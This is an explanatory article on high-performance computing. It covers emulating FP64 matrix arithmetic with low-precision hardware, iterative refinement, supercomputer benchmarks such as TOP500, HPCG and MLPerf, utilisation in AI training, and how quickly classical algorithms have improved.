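An FP64 multiplier takes up as much room as about 175 multipliers for the 8-bit format E4M3, if a multiplier's size grows with the square of the significand's width. Nvidia, which now designs its main GPUs for AI, has stopped increasing native FP64 speed. The table separates vector units, which apply one operation to a list of numbers, from matrix units. Its figures come from Nvidia, AMD and The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*.

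| Chip | Year | Native FP64, vector (teraFLOP/s) | Native FP64, matrix (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 34 | 67 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 40 | 40 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 33 | no separate figure |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| AMD MI430X | expected 2027 | 288 (projected) | no separate figure |

Rubin's double-precision (FP64) vector rate is slightly below that of the four-year-old H100. Nvidia also advertises 200 teraFLOP/s of FP64 matrix performance for Rubin, but this figure relies on emulation, in which software combines many low-precision operations to produce each double-precision result.

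### Cutting numbers into slices

The usual emulation method is the Ozaki scheme, named after Katsuhisa Ozaki, one of four mathematicians who published it in 2012. It multiplies two matrices in four steps:

1. Multiply each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, so that the entries become whole numbers.
2. Cut each whole number into slices short enough for the low-precision format.
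3. Multiply the slices of the first matrix by those of the second. The slices are so short that the hardware makes no rounding errors.
4. Shift each product to its proper place value and add them all up in high precision.

Suppose the hardware can only multiply single digits, and one entry of the answer is the row (23, 41) times the column (14, 21). The correct result is 23 × 14 + 41 × 21 = 1,183. Cutting each number into tens and units gives:

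- tens times tens: 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, which counts as 1,000
- tens times units: 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12, which counts as 120
- units times tens: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, which counts as 50
- units times units: 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13

The total is exactly 1,183. Two slices per matrix took four products, and *s* slices take up to *s*². In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) report that FP64 accuracy requires seven or eight 8-bit slices. Eight slices take up to 64 matrix products, but some are too small to affect the result, and skipping them leaves about 36.

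### Using remainders instead

Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025), in *Ozaki Scheme II*, replaced the slices with remainders. The program divides every whole number by several different divisors, called moduli, and keeps only the remainders. It then does one matrix multiplication per modulus. The moduli must have no common factors. For the same row and column, with moduli of 5, 7, 8 and 9:

| Modulus | Row | Column | Sum of products | Remainder |
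|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 13 | 3 |
| 7 | 2, 6 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 7, 1 | 6, 5 | 47 | 7 |
| 9 | 5, 5 | 5, 3 | 40 | 4 |

By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, only one whole number from 0 to 2,519 (5 × 7 × 8 × 9 − 1) leaves the remainders 3, 0, 7 and 4. To find it, the program multiplies each remainder by a fixed weight that leaves a remainder of 1 for its own modulus and 0 for the others. The weighted sum is 3 × 2,016 + 0 × 1,800 + 7 × 945 + 4 × 280 = 13,783, and dividing that by 2,520 leaves a remainder of 1,183.

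The remainder method needs four products in this example, the same number as slicing, but it needs fewer than slicing for longer numbers. An FP64 significand has 53 bits, so the product of two has up to 106. Adding 4,096 such products takes another 12 bits, and the sign takes one, for a total of 119. A modulus just below 256 supplies slightly less than 8 bits, so the program needs 16 moduli and 16 products, compared with 36 to 64 for eight slices. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) gives a similar figure of 15 to 19 products. On Nvidia's GB200, the remainder method runs twice as fast as slicing, according to Nvidia's *Faster Scientific Simulations with New FP64 Algorithms in NVIDIA cuBLAS* (2026).

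The 8-bit integer format INT8 suits this method well, but the B300 has little INT8 hardware, so fast emulation there has to use FP8. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) explains that the remainders in the FP8 version are too long for a single E4M3 number. The program splits each remainder in two and combines the halves with three matrix multiplications per modulus. With 12 moduli and one extra product, one FP64 matrix product takes 37 FP8 matrix products.

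### The speed-up depends on the native hardware

Świrydowicz and colleagues timed the second scheme on three current GPUs. The table shows their results for large matrices and an older result for Nvidia's GH200 from *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications*.

| Chip | Native (teraFLOP/s) | Emulated (teraFLOP/s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 (INT8, 14 moduli) | 60.9 | 71.1 | 1.2 |
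| MI355X (INT8, 16 moduli) | 64.4 | 136.3 | 2.1 |
| B200 (INT8, 16 moduli) | 35.9 | 131.1 | 3.6 |
| GB300 (FP8, 12 moduli) | 1.1 | 74.2 | 67 |

The emulated speeds are all within a factor of two of each other. The GB300's 67-fold speed-up is large because its native FP64 is slow, and the chip is barely faster with emulation than the H100's matrix units are without it. Similarly, Nvidia measured up to 175 teraFLOP/s on Rubin with emulation, which is 5.5 times the chip's native speed but only 2.6 times the H100's native matrix rate.

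Emulation also runs well below its theoretical limit. The B200's INT8 rate is 112.5 times its FP64 rate, so emulation with 16 INT8 products should be 7.0 times faster than native FP64, about twice the measured speed-up. Much of the difference is time spent converting the inputs and reassembling the results. That time grows with the square of the matrix size, while multiplication time grows with the cube, so the conversion and reassembly take a larger share of the total for small matrices. On the MI355X, emulating a 1,024 × 1,024 product with 16 moduli is about six times slower than computing it natively.

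### Iterative refinement

Emulation makes every matrix product accurate. Iterative refinement allows the intermediate work to be rough and makes only the final answer accurate. To solve a system of equations Ax = b, a program:

1. factors the matrix A in low precision and uses the factors to find an approximate x
2. calculates the remaining error, b − Ax, in high precision
3. uses the same low-precision factors to solve for a correction
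4. adds the correction to x and returns to step 2 until the error is small enough

If low-precision hardware can store 1/3 only as 0.3, its first answer to the equation 3x = 1 is 0.3. Since 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, this leaves an error of 0.1. Multiplying that error by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03, so the second answer is 0.33. The third is 0.333, and each further pass adds a digit.

For a matrix with 10,000 rows, the factorisation takes about 670 billion operations and each correction about 0.4 billion. Even a dozen corrections add less than 1% to the operation count, so nearly all the operations run at low-precision speed. The supercomputer benchmark HPL-MxP uses a version of this method.

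Refinement fails when the rough solution is so inaccurate that the corrections make it worse. If the hardware stored 1/3 as 0.7, the error would grow by 10% with each pass. For a matrix, the risk depends on the condition number, which measures how much small changes in the input can change the solution. Each pass multiplies the error by roughly the condition number times the rounding error of the low-precision format. FP16 has a rounding error of about 0.0005, so each pass shrinks the error about 20-fold when the condition number is 100, but the method may not converge when it is above about 2,000. With FP32 the limit is roughly 17 million. Variants that use the rough factors only to guide another iterative solver can work with higher condition numbers.

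### Tests on real programs

Nvidia added FP64 emulation to cuBLAS, its matrix library, in 2025. The software inspects the inputs, chooses how many bits to use, and uses native FP64 instead if emulation would be slower or less accurate. Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports tests on three scientific programs.

The materials simulator Quantum Espresso ran 1.5 times as fast from start to finish with the automatic settings. When the testers reduced the significand to 39 bits, it ran nearly three times as fast and the results still agreed to 12 digits. The test card, an RTX PRO 6000, has very little native FP64 hardware, which makes a speed-up easier to achieve. In BerkeleyGW, which calculates how electrons change energy states, results stayed within the accepted tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. Matrix products in the weather library ecTrans sped up 2.4-fold,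 but that test emulated FP32 with BF16, so it isn't evidence about FP64.

Nvidia's November 2026 release gives larger gains for BerkeleyGW, 6.6-fold over native complex matrix multiplication on Rubin and 3.9-fold on the GB200. Some of the gain comes from a second algorithm that multiplies complex matrices with two real multiplications instead of four.

The release also reports a smaller gain for a full quantum chemistry calculation. Matrix multiplication alone ran up to 5.5 times as fast on Rubin and 3.9 times as fast on the GB200, but the full calculation ran only 2 and 1.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that about 61% of the original running time on Rubin was spent on work that sped up, compared with about 38% on the GB200. Rubin's faster memory is probably one reason for its higher share, because it shortens the rest of the program.

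### Could FP8 replace FP64 hardware?

*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for emulation. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, argues that FP8 matrix operations could do most of the multiplication in programs that consist mainly of matrix work, alongside integer arithmetic and some native FP64.

Matsuoka models the ceiling for emulated FP64 by dividing a chip's FP8 rate by the 37 products, which gives about 135 teraFLOP/s for the B300 and 473 for Rubin. The GB300 measurement above reached 55% of the B300 limit. After Nvidia engineers reviewed an earlier version, Matsuoka added the time needed to convert the inputs, which roughly halves Rubin's limit for large square matrices to 235 teraFLOP/s. Nvidia's advertised 200 is not far below that. But Nvidia's library uses integer units, and Rubin has a new number format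 for emulation, so a limit calculated for FP8 may not apply.

The paper also covers programs that memory speed normally limits, such as a stencil, which updates each point of a grid from its neighbours and does about half an operation for every byte it reads. The B300 can read 8 terabytes a second, enough for 4 teraFLOP/s, but its native FP64 units can do only 1.3. In Matsuoka's model, emulation removes this limit if the chip keeps all the intermediate pieces in its own fast memory. But a three-dimensional Fourier transform would still take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as memory speed allows, and multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector works better on native FP64 for now.

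### AMD's objections

AMD, which sells chips with far more native FP64, has been the main critic of emulation. Nicholas Malaya, an AMD fellow, argued in remarks reported by TechBriefly that emulation works on benchmarks such as Linpack, but that with less well-conditioned systems "it starts to break down". A later AMD paper by Świrydowicz and colleagues, including Malaya, does not support this for matrix multiplication. They multiplied matrices with condition numbers up to 10¹⁷, and with enough moduli the emulated results stayed close to the native ones throughout. The emulated results were also identical on all three GPUs tested, while the native ones differed. Native FP64 is unreliable at such high condition numbers, so the test shows only that emulation is no worse.

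Badly scaled inputs cause errors in emulation. The same team multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same result as before. The emulated result lost accuracy as the range of powers widened, and was visibly wrong once they ran from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴. Each row has a single scale, so one very large entry makes the small ones lose their last digits, as an outlier does in a 4-bit block. AMD ran this test on RIKEN's software with a fixed number of moduli, so the test did not cover the input check in Nvidia's library. If that check sends a large multiplication back to native FP64 on a GB300, the job loses the speed-up from emulation. AMD measured a speed-up of about 8 to 11 times for INT8 emulation of large matrices on that chip, and Nvidia's library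 also emulates with integer units.

INT8 emulation also needs more memory. Three matrices, each with 40,960 rows and columns, take up 37.5 gigabytes, and emulation needs another 64 to 83 gigabytes of working space, for a total of 2.6 to 3.1 times as much. Dan Ernst, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing products, replied that the overhead applies to one operation, not the whole program, and that the matrices are typically a few gigabytes. Malaya also objected that emulation handles negative zero, infinities and invalid results differently from the IEEE floating-point standard. Ernst conceded some gaps but said that negative zero rarely matters to users and that Nvidia has added checks for the other two.

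AMD's best argument is that most simulations do little matrix multiplication. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 11 programs and benchmarks and found that FP64 matrix multiplication did not dominate in 10 of them. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Kampman (2026) reports in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X* that AMD used that figure to promote its new chip. But the sample is small and includes no quantum chemistry program like the ones Nvidia tested, so the true share could well be higher.

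Ernst replies that memory speed limits most of the other programs, so more FP64 units would sit idle. Whether that is true depends on the chip. Rubin can do 1.5 FP64 operations for each byte it reads, and any program that needs more than that is limited by arithmetic speed instead. AMD estimates that this would apply to about 50 of the 131 pieces of code it measured. Those 50 would run no faster on Rubin than on an H100 that kept its vector units busy. AMD's own AI chip, the MI455X, has only 5 teraFLOP/s of FP64, which would limit about 100 of the 131.

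### The opposite bet

AMD is building the MI430X for simulation. In May 2026, AMD (2026) projected more than 200 teraFLOP/s of native FP64. It has since raised the projection to 288 teraFLOP/s, which is 8.7 times Rubin's native rate and also higher than Rubin's emulated rate. The drawback is that AMD has to make separate compute dies for the chip, with fewer AI units than the MI455X (heise online, *Back to basics*). Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans to install the MI430X in its Discovery supercomputer in 2028.

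Nvidia is also planning a chip for simulation. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, reports that the chip is due in 2028 and has hardware for faster access to scattered data, which matrix emulation does not provide. Nvidia has not disclosed the chip's FP64 rate.

How much emulation helps on Rubin depends on the program. The table is based on assumed rates of 175 teraFLOP/s for large matrix products and 33 teraFLOP/s for all other FP64 work, and does not account for memory limits.

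| Share of operations in large matrix products | Average speed (teraFLOP/s) | Gain over native FP64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 56 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 122 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 175 | 5.3 |

An algorithm can use fast low-precision hardware to produce fast double-precision results for programs that consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication, but a fluid dynamics program that mostly uses the vector units gains almost nothing.

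## Peak speed and measured speed

Fluid dynamics programs often run far below even a chip's native FP64 peak, because the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Other programs lose time when chips wait for data from each other, or when one core has to finish a step before the rest can continue. Epoch AI cites typical utilisation of 5 to 20% for common supercomputing programs and 20 to 70% for AI training.

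### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates the highest speed a program can reach on a given chip:

> attainable speed = the lesser of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move to or from its main memory each second. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves. Attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays there.

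Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 990 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and 1,980 trillion operations a second in INT8, and its memory bandwidth is 3.3 terabytes a second. When the chip runs a language model, it multiplies every weight by an activation for each token and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per weight. An FP16 weight is two bytes, so processing a single token takes one operation per byte of weights read. If the chip processes many users' tokens together, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

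| Tokens processed together | FP16 operations per byte | FP16 speed (trillion operations/s) | INT8 operations per byte | INT8 speed (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 330 | 200 | 660 |
| 300 | 300 | 990 | 600 | 1,980 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 2,000 | 1,980 |

The chip runs at 0.3% of its peak when it processes one token at a time and needs 300 at a time to reach the peak. These figures are the same in either format because INT8 doubles both the peak and the operations per byte. Real speeds are lower than those in the table, which exclude the time to read the activations and are calculated as if reading and arithmetic overlapped perfectly.

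INT8 doubles the speed in every row of the table only because the program also stores its weights in 8 bits. If it stored them in FP16 and converted them after reading, 100 tokens would still run at 330 trillion operations a second despite the faster arithmetic units.

The same calculation applies to the links between chips. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips over Nvidia's NVLink, but only 128 over PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer. To stay at its FP16 peak, it has to do 1,100 operations for every byte that arrives over NVLink, or 7,700 for every byte over PCIe.

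### The memory bandwidth gap

Arithmetic has sped up much more than memory, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI studied 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 and found that peak FP32 throughput doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years. Over 13 years, these rates compound to a 50-fold gain in arithmetic and a ninefold gain in bandwidth. To keep a chip busy, a program in 2023 therefore had to do about 5.6 times as much arithmetic per byte as in 2010. That factor could be anywhere between 2.5 and 8, because the plausible doubling time for bandwidth runs from three to five years.

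A larger set of 1,948 GPUs goes back to 2006 and shows a similar gap, with bandwidth doubling every 3.6 years.

The newest chips have narrowed the difference in growth rates. The table uses the H100 figures above and 8-bit peaks for the other two chips calculated from Matsuoka's emulation limits.

| Chip | Year | 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Operations per byte needed to reach peak |
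|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1,980 | 3.3 | 600 |
| B300 | 2025 | 5,000 | 8 | 625 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 22 | 795 |

From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 6.7-fold in four years, far faster than the older trend. Peak arithmetic speed still grew faster, but its growth factor was only a third larger. The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth is wider in 4-bit formats. Going from 8 bits to 4 triples the B300's peak arithmetic speed but only halves the size of the data, so the chip has to use each weight for 1.5 times as many tokens to reach its peak.

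### What the supercomputer benchmarks run

High-Performance Linpack (HPL) is the version of Linpack that the TOP500 uses. It solves a dense system of equations, in which nearly every number in the matrix is non-zero. For a matrix with *n* rows, this takes about ⅔*n*³ operations on 8*n*² bytes of data. If the computer could read each number just once, it would do *n* ÷ 12 operations per byte, or more than 800 for 10,000 rows. Larger matrices allow even more reuse of each number, so HPL depends very little on memory speed.

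The TOP500 list's editors chose Linpack because they wanted a reasonable upper bound on the speed of real programs and because Linpack had the most published results (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015, *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*). HPL calculates the number of operations from the problem size instead of counting them. Its rules also forbid methods that need fewer operations, so TOP500 scores do not include algorithmic gains of that kind.

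HPCG, or High-Performance Conjugate Gradients, solves a sparse system of equations, in which most of the matrix entries are zero. The computer stores only the non-zero values, each with its column number. A value takes 8 bytes and its column number usually takes 4. The computer does one multiplication and one addition for each value, or about one operation for every six bytes. On an H100, the roofline formula gives a limit of 0.55 teraFLOP/s, or 0.8% of the chip's FP64 matrix peak.

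Jack Dongarra, who helped create the HPL and HPCG tests, told Data Center Knowledge that "we don't really solve dense matrix problems at scale" any more, and that supercomputers are for large sparse problems. In the same article, the chip engineer Shekhar Borkar said that leading machines average 72% of peak on HPL and 2.3% on HPCG, and argued that designers should try to double the HPCG share even if the HPL score suffers.

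HPL-MxP solves a dense linear system mostly in low-precision arithmetic, then uses iterative refinement to reach FP64 accuracy. Its score is the standard operation count for such a system divided by the run time, so it can exceed the machine's FP64 peak.

### LineShine and El Capitan

LineShine took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 and kept it in November. The scores below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and are in exaFLOP/s, with the share of FP64 peak in brackets. Fugaku is a Japanese machine with no GPUs.

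| | LineShine | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak | 2.736 | 2.821 | 0.537 |
| HPL | 2.198 (80%) | 1.809 (64%) | 0.442 (82%) |
| HPCG | 0.0220 (0.8%) | 0.0174 (0.6%) | 0.0160 (3.0%) |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 | 16.7 | 2.0 |
| HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | 3.6 | 9.2 | 4.5 |

The ranking of the machines depends on the benchmark. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has the highest peak speed, but LineShine reaches a larger share of its own peak and scores highest on HPL. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan is 2.1 times as fast as LineShine. Fugaku has only a quarter of El Capitan's HPL score but comes within 8% of El Capitan's score on HPCG.

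LineShine gains less from low precision because it has only CPUs, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan's AMD accelerators have matrix units that are much faster in narrow formats than in FP64. A CPU that only packs four 16-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number would speed up by at most a factor of four, and LineShine's factor of 3.6 is close to that.

El Capitan's ratio of 9.2 is slightly too low because it compares runs on different numbers of cores. The HPL-MxP run used about 11.04 million cores, while the HPL score of 1.809 exaflops comes from a later run on 11.34 million. Dividing the HPL-MxP score by the older HPL score of 1.742 exaflops, from the smaller configuration, gives 9.6.

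A large ratio can also mean that a machine is slow in FP64. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia B200 chips, has the highest ratio on the list, 24.4, but its HPL-MxP score is 3.3 exaFLOP/s, less than half of LineShine's.

*Finally, how many efficiencies supercomputers have?* (2020) reports that only three of the top ten supercomputers at the time used all their cores for HPCG, although all ten did for HPL. Using fewer cores makes a machine look more efficient on HPCG than it would be at full size.

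The best real programs come much closer to HPL than to HPCG. Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's top Linpack score with the speed of the program that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. From 1993 to 2014, the winners averaged 50% of the Linpack score, or 45% without obvious outliers. Their speed grew 85% a year, compared with 89% for the top Linpack score. But experts tune prize-winning programs for one machine, so the 5 to 20% of peak that Epoch AI cites is a better guide to ordinary programs.

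### From ASCI White to LineShine

The published specifications divide LineShine's gain over ASCI White, the leader in November 2000, almost exactly:

| | ASCI White | LineShine | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 8,192 | 45,360 | 5.5 |
| Cores per processor | 1 | 304 | 304 |
| Clock rate | 375 MHz | 1,550 MHz | 4.1 |
| FP64 operations per core per cycle | 4 | 128 | 32 |
| Utilisation on HPL | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
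| HPL score | 4.94 teraFLOP/s | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 445,000 |

Most of the gain came from parallel hardware inside each processor. Extra cores and wider arithmetic units together contributed a factor of almost 10,000, while faster clocks contributed a factor of about four. Higher utilisation contributed a factor of two, or 1.4 if measured from ASCI White's improved score of June 2001.

The top score grew much faster in the first half of the period. It roughly doubled every year until June 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 took first place with 33.9 petaFLOP/s. From then to November 2026, it grew about 37% a year. One record-breaking machine can shift these rates, but growth across the rest of the list slowed at about the same time. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, told Data Center Knowledge that performance grew about 80% a year until 2013 and about 40% a year afterwards. *Analysis of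 the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) also dates the slowdown to 2013 and finds that later growth matches Moore's law.

Growth in the speed of the last-placed machine slowed earlier, from a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 to 1.55 after that, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. In a talk reported by The Next Platform, Strohmaier linked this earlier slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Once new chips stopped delivering so much extra performance for the same money, some buyers of smaller machines spent less on speed. He suggested that the largest machines were affected later because government laboratories have fairly stable annual budgets.

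Strohmaier and colleagues also separated the effect of faster processors from that of larger machines, using new systems without accelerators or other special processors. Speed per processor grew 45% a year both before and after 2008, because extra cores made up for the stalled speed of each core. The number of processors per machine grew 29% a year before 2008 and only 7% a year afterwards. Together, these give growth of 87% a year before 2008 (1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87) and 55% a year afterwards (1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55), close to the measured growth of the last-placed machine.

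In this breakdown, processors kept getting faster at the old rate up to 2015, but buyers added fewer of them than before. The breakdown therefore does not support Data Center Knowledge's claim that Moore's law is to blame for the slowdown in those years. It is weaker evidence about recent machines, because 277 of the 500 systems in June 2026 had accelerators.

Growth at the bottom of the list has slowed again since then. The last-placed machine's speed rose from 165 teraFLOP/s in 2015 to 2.857 petaFLOP/s in November 2026, or about 28% a year.

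LineShine leads El Capitan partly because it uses more electricity. It draws 42.2 megawatts to El Capitan's 29.7, which is 42% more power for a 22% higher HPL score. If El Capitan were enlarged to draw as much power as LineShine at its current efficiency, it would reach about 2.57 exaFLOP/s and retake first place.

### What the TOP500 leaves out

The TOP500 covers only machines that "happened to submit benchmark results" (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, 2025). TechSpot (2026) reports that Chinese institutions have been largely absent since 2023 and that Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems as relations with the United States worsened. Nobody outside the project had announced LineShine before it appeared at the top of the list.

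One decision about whether to list a machine can change the apparent trend. The combined HPL score of all 500 machines rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaFLOP/s in the first half of 2026, and LineShine accounted for 59% of the increase. If its owners had kept it off the list, El Capitan would still be first and the top score would be 18% lower. The top score's average growth since 2013 would fall only from about 37% to about 35% a year.

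Most AI data centres are also missing from the Top500 list. Microsoft's Eagle, which ranked seventh in June 2026, is an exception. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted in 2025 that the list had no figures for the machines that xAI and OpenAI use. Their owners have little reason to run a test of FP64 arithmetic, which AI training hardly needs.

A rough calculation shows how much computing this leaves out. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI chips equal more than 15 million H100s in computing power, and that five American companies control about 71% of it. Eagle, which uses H100s, reaches 66% of its peak on HPL. At that rate, about 440,000 H100s, or 3% of the installed total, could match the combined score of the whole November 2026 list. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI counts H100 equivalents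 by their speed at AI arithmetic, and many newer chips are slower in FP64.

In November 2026, only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026). Until about 2012, an average of 190 systems changed every six months. The top ten stayed the same in November 2026, and the combined score rose just 4.4%, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. One new South Korean machine, with 0.34 exaFLOP/s, accounted for about 40% of that increase.

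The organisers say new hardware now goes to "AI factories" instead. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, also links the record low to demand from AI data centres. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The list can still show how fast the submitted machines solve dense systems of linear equations, but it no longer reliably measures how much computing power the world is adding.

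### MLPerf

MLPerf, from the industry group MLCommons, tests AI systems on complete tasks. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality. If a low-precision format makes the model learn more slowly, the extra steps add to the measured time. The inference tests measure how many queries a system can answer per second while meeting a minimum accuracy and, in some cases, a response time limit.

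These are some of the results Nvidia and its partners have reported for large language models. MLPerf runs only a short part of their training, so the times are far shorter than those of a full training run.

| Model and date | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2023 | 3,584 H100 | 10.9 | 39,100 |
| GPT-3, November 2023 | 10,752 H100 | 3.9 | 41,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, June 2025 | 2,496 Blackwell | 27.3 | 68,100 |
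| Llama 3.1 405B, November 2025 | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.8 | 48,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, November 2025 | 5,120 Blackwell | 10.0 | 51,200 |

The GPT-3 time fell 2.8-fold in five months, but Nvidia used three times as many chips of the same type. Total chip time rose by 7%, so none of the speed-up came from better hardware or software per chip.

The Llama results do include a gain per chip. With almost the same number of chips, the time fell from 27.3 to 18.8 minutes, and chip time fell by a factor of 1.42. Nvidia had moved from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic and improved its software between the two rounds, and the results do not show how much each change contributed. Doubling the number of chips then made the job 1.88 times as fast. The best time in the later round was 2.7 times as fast as the best in the earlier one, but it used 2.05 times as many chips.

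MLPerf also replaces its models as they go out of date. It switched from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 for its largest training test in 2025, and the two sets of times are not comparable. Measuring a long-term trend requires linking the old and new tests, as with SPEC CPU.

### Utilisation in large training runs

Adding chips usually lowers utilisation, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. Meta reported 43% of peak on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384 when training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in BF16. So doubling the number of chips gave about 1.9 times the speed, much like the doubling in the MLPerf test. In a later training stage with much longer texts, utilisation was 38%.

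Utilisation can also fall because a faster format raises the peak. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active per token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, or about 340 teraFLOP/s per chip.

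DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. DeepSeek's speed was 35% of the 16-bit peak but only 17% of the 8-bit peak. The 17% figure better measures how much of the hardware's speed it used, because most of its matrix multiplications ran in FP8. The 35% figure is fairer for a comparison with Meta's BF16 run, and on that basis each of DeepSeek's chips did less useful arithmetic per second than Meta's, despite the faster format. However, the two models have very different designs. V3's sub-networks add communication between chips, and the H800 has slower links than the H100.

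## Faster algorithms for classical problems

The rules of Linpack forbid methods that need fewer operations, but most computer users can switch to a better method whenever they find one. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Its gain over an older algorithm is:

> algorithmic gain = operations with the old method ÷ operations with the new method

This is the first ratio in the speed-up formula, and its value usually depends on the size of the problem.

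### Why the gain depends on problem size

A simple way to sort a list of *n* names is to compare every name with every other, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes about n × log₂ n steps.

| Names | n² | n log₂ n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |

These formulas leave out constants. If each step of merge sort took 100 times as long as a step of the simple method, merge sort would lose its advantage for 1,000 names but would still be 500 times faster for a million. Computer scientists write O(n²) for a method whose step count grows no faster than some constant times n². An improvement in this formula is called an asymptotic gain, and it guarantees fewer steps only for large enough problems.

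*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of the maximum subarray problem, the task of finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. The times below assume a billion steps per second.

| Year | Steps | Time for 1,000 numbers | Time for 1 million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 1 second | 32 years |
| by 1979 | n² | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |
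| by 1979 | n log₂ n | 10 microseconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 1982 | n | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |

The 1982 method goes through the list once, keeping a running total and resetting it to zero whenever it becomes negative. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the totals are 3, 0, 4, 3, 5, 0, 1. The largest total, 5, is the sum of the run 4, −1, 2. Any method has to read all *n* numbers, so no later algorithm could have a running time that grows more slowly than *n*. The whole algorithmic gain came within five years, and most of the speed-up since then has come from hardware.

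### A survey of 113 problems

In 2010, scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, algorithms had improved performance far more than processors had. Their evidence came only from linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson checked the claim more broadly, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace algorithms for 113 families of problems. They counted only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and compared how many steps each takes in the worst case.

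| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only once the problem size reached about a trillion. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

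The biggest gains came from replacing methods whose step count grows exponentially. If each additional item doubles the number of steps, a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. For 100 items, such a method takes about 10³⁰ steps, which is out of reach for any computer, while a method that takes n³ steps for n items needs only a million. In 31% of the families, the first known method was exponential or worse.

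This progress is irregular, which average annual rates do not show. From 1977 to 2019, algorithms for the maximum subarray problem improved by an average of 39% a year for 1,000 numbers and 93% a year for a million, but all of that improvement came by 1982.

The survey's averages start as early as 1940, so they don't measure progress since 2000. Algorithm designers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. One reason is that many problems already have an asymptotically optimal method. *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), the abstract of a keynote talk, reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems do.

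Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with SPEC's integer benchmark from 1978 to 2017, which leaves out GPUs and larger machines. They also left out parallel algorithms and approximate methods, so their comparison excludes important gains in both hardware and algorithms.

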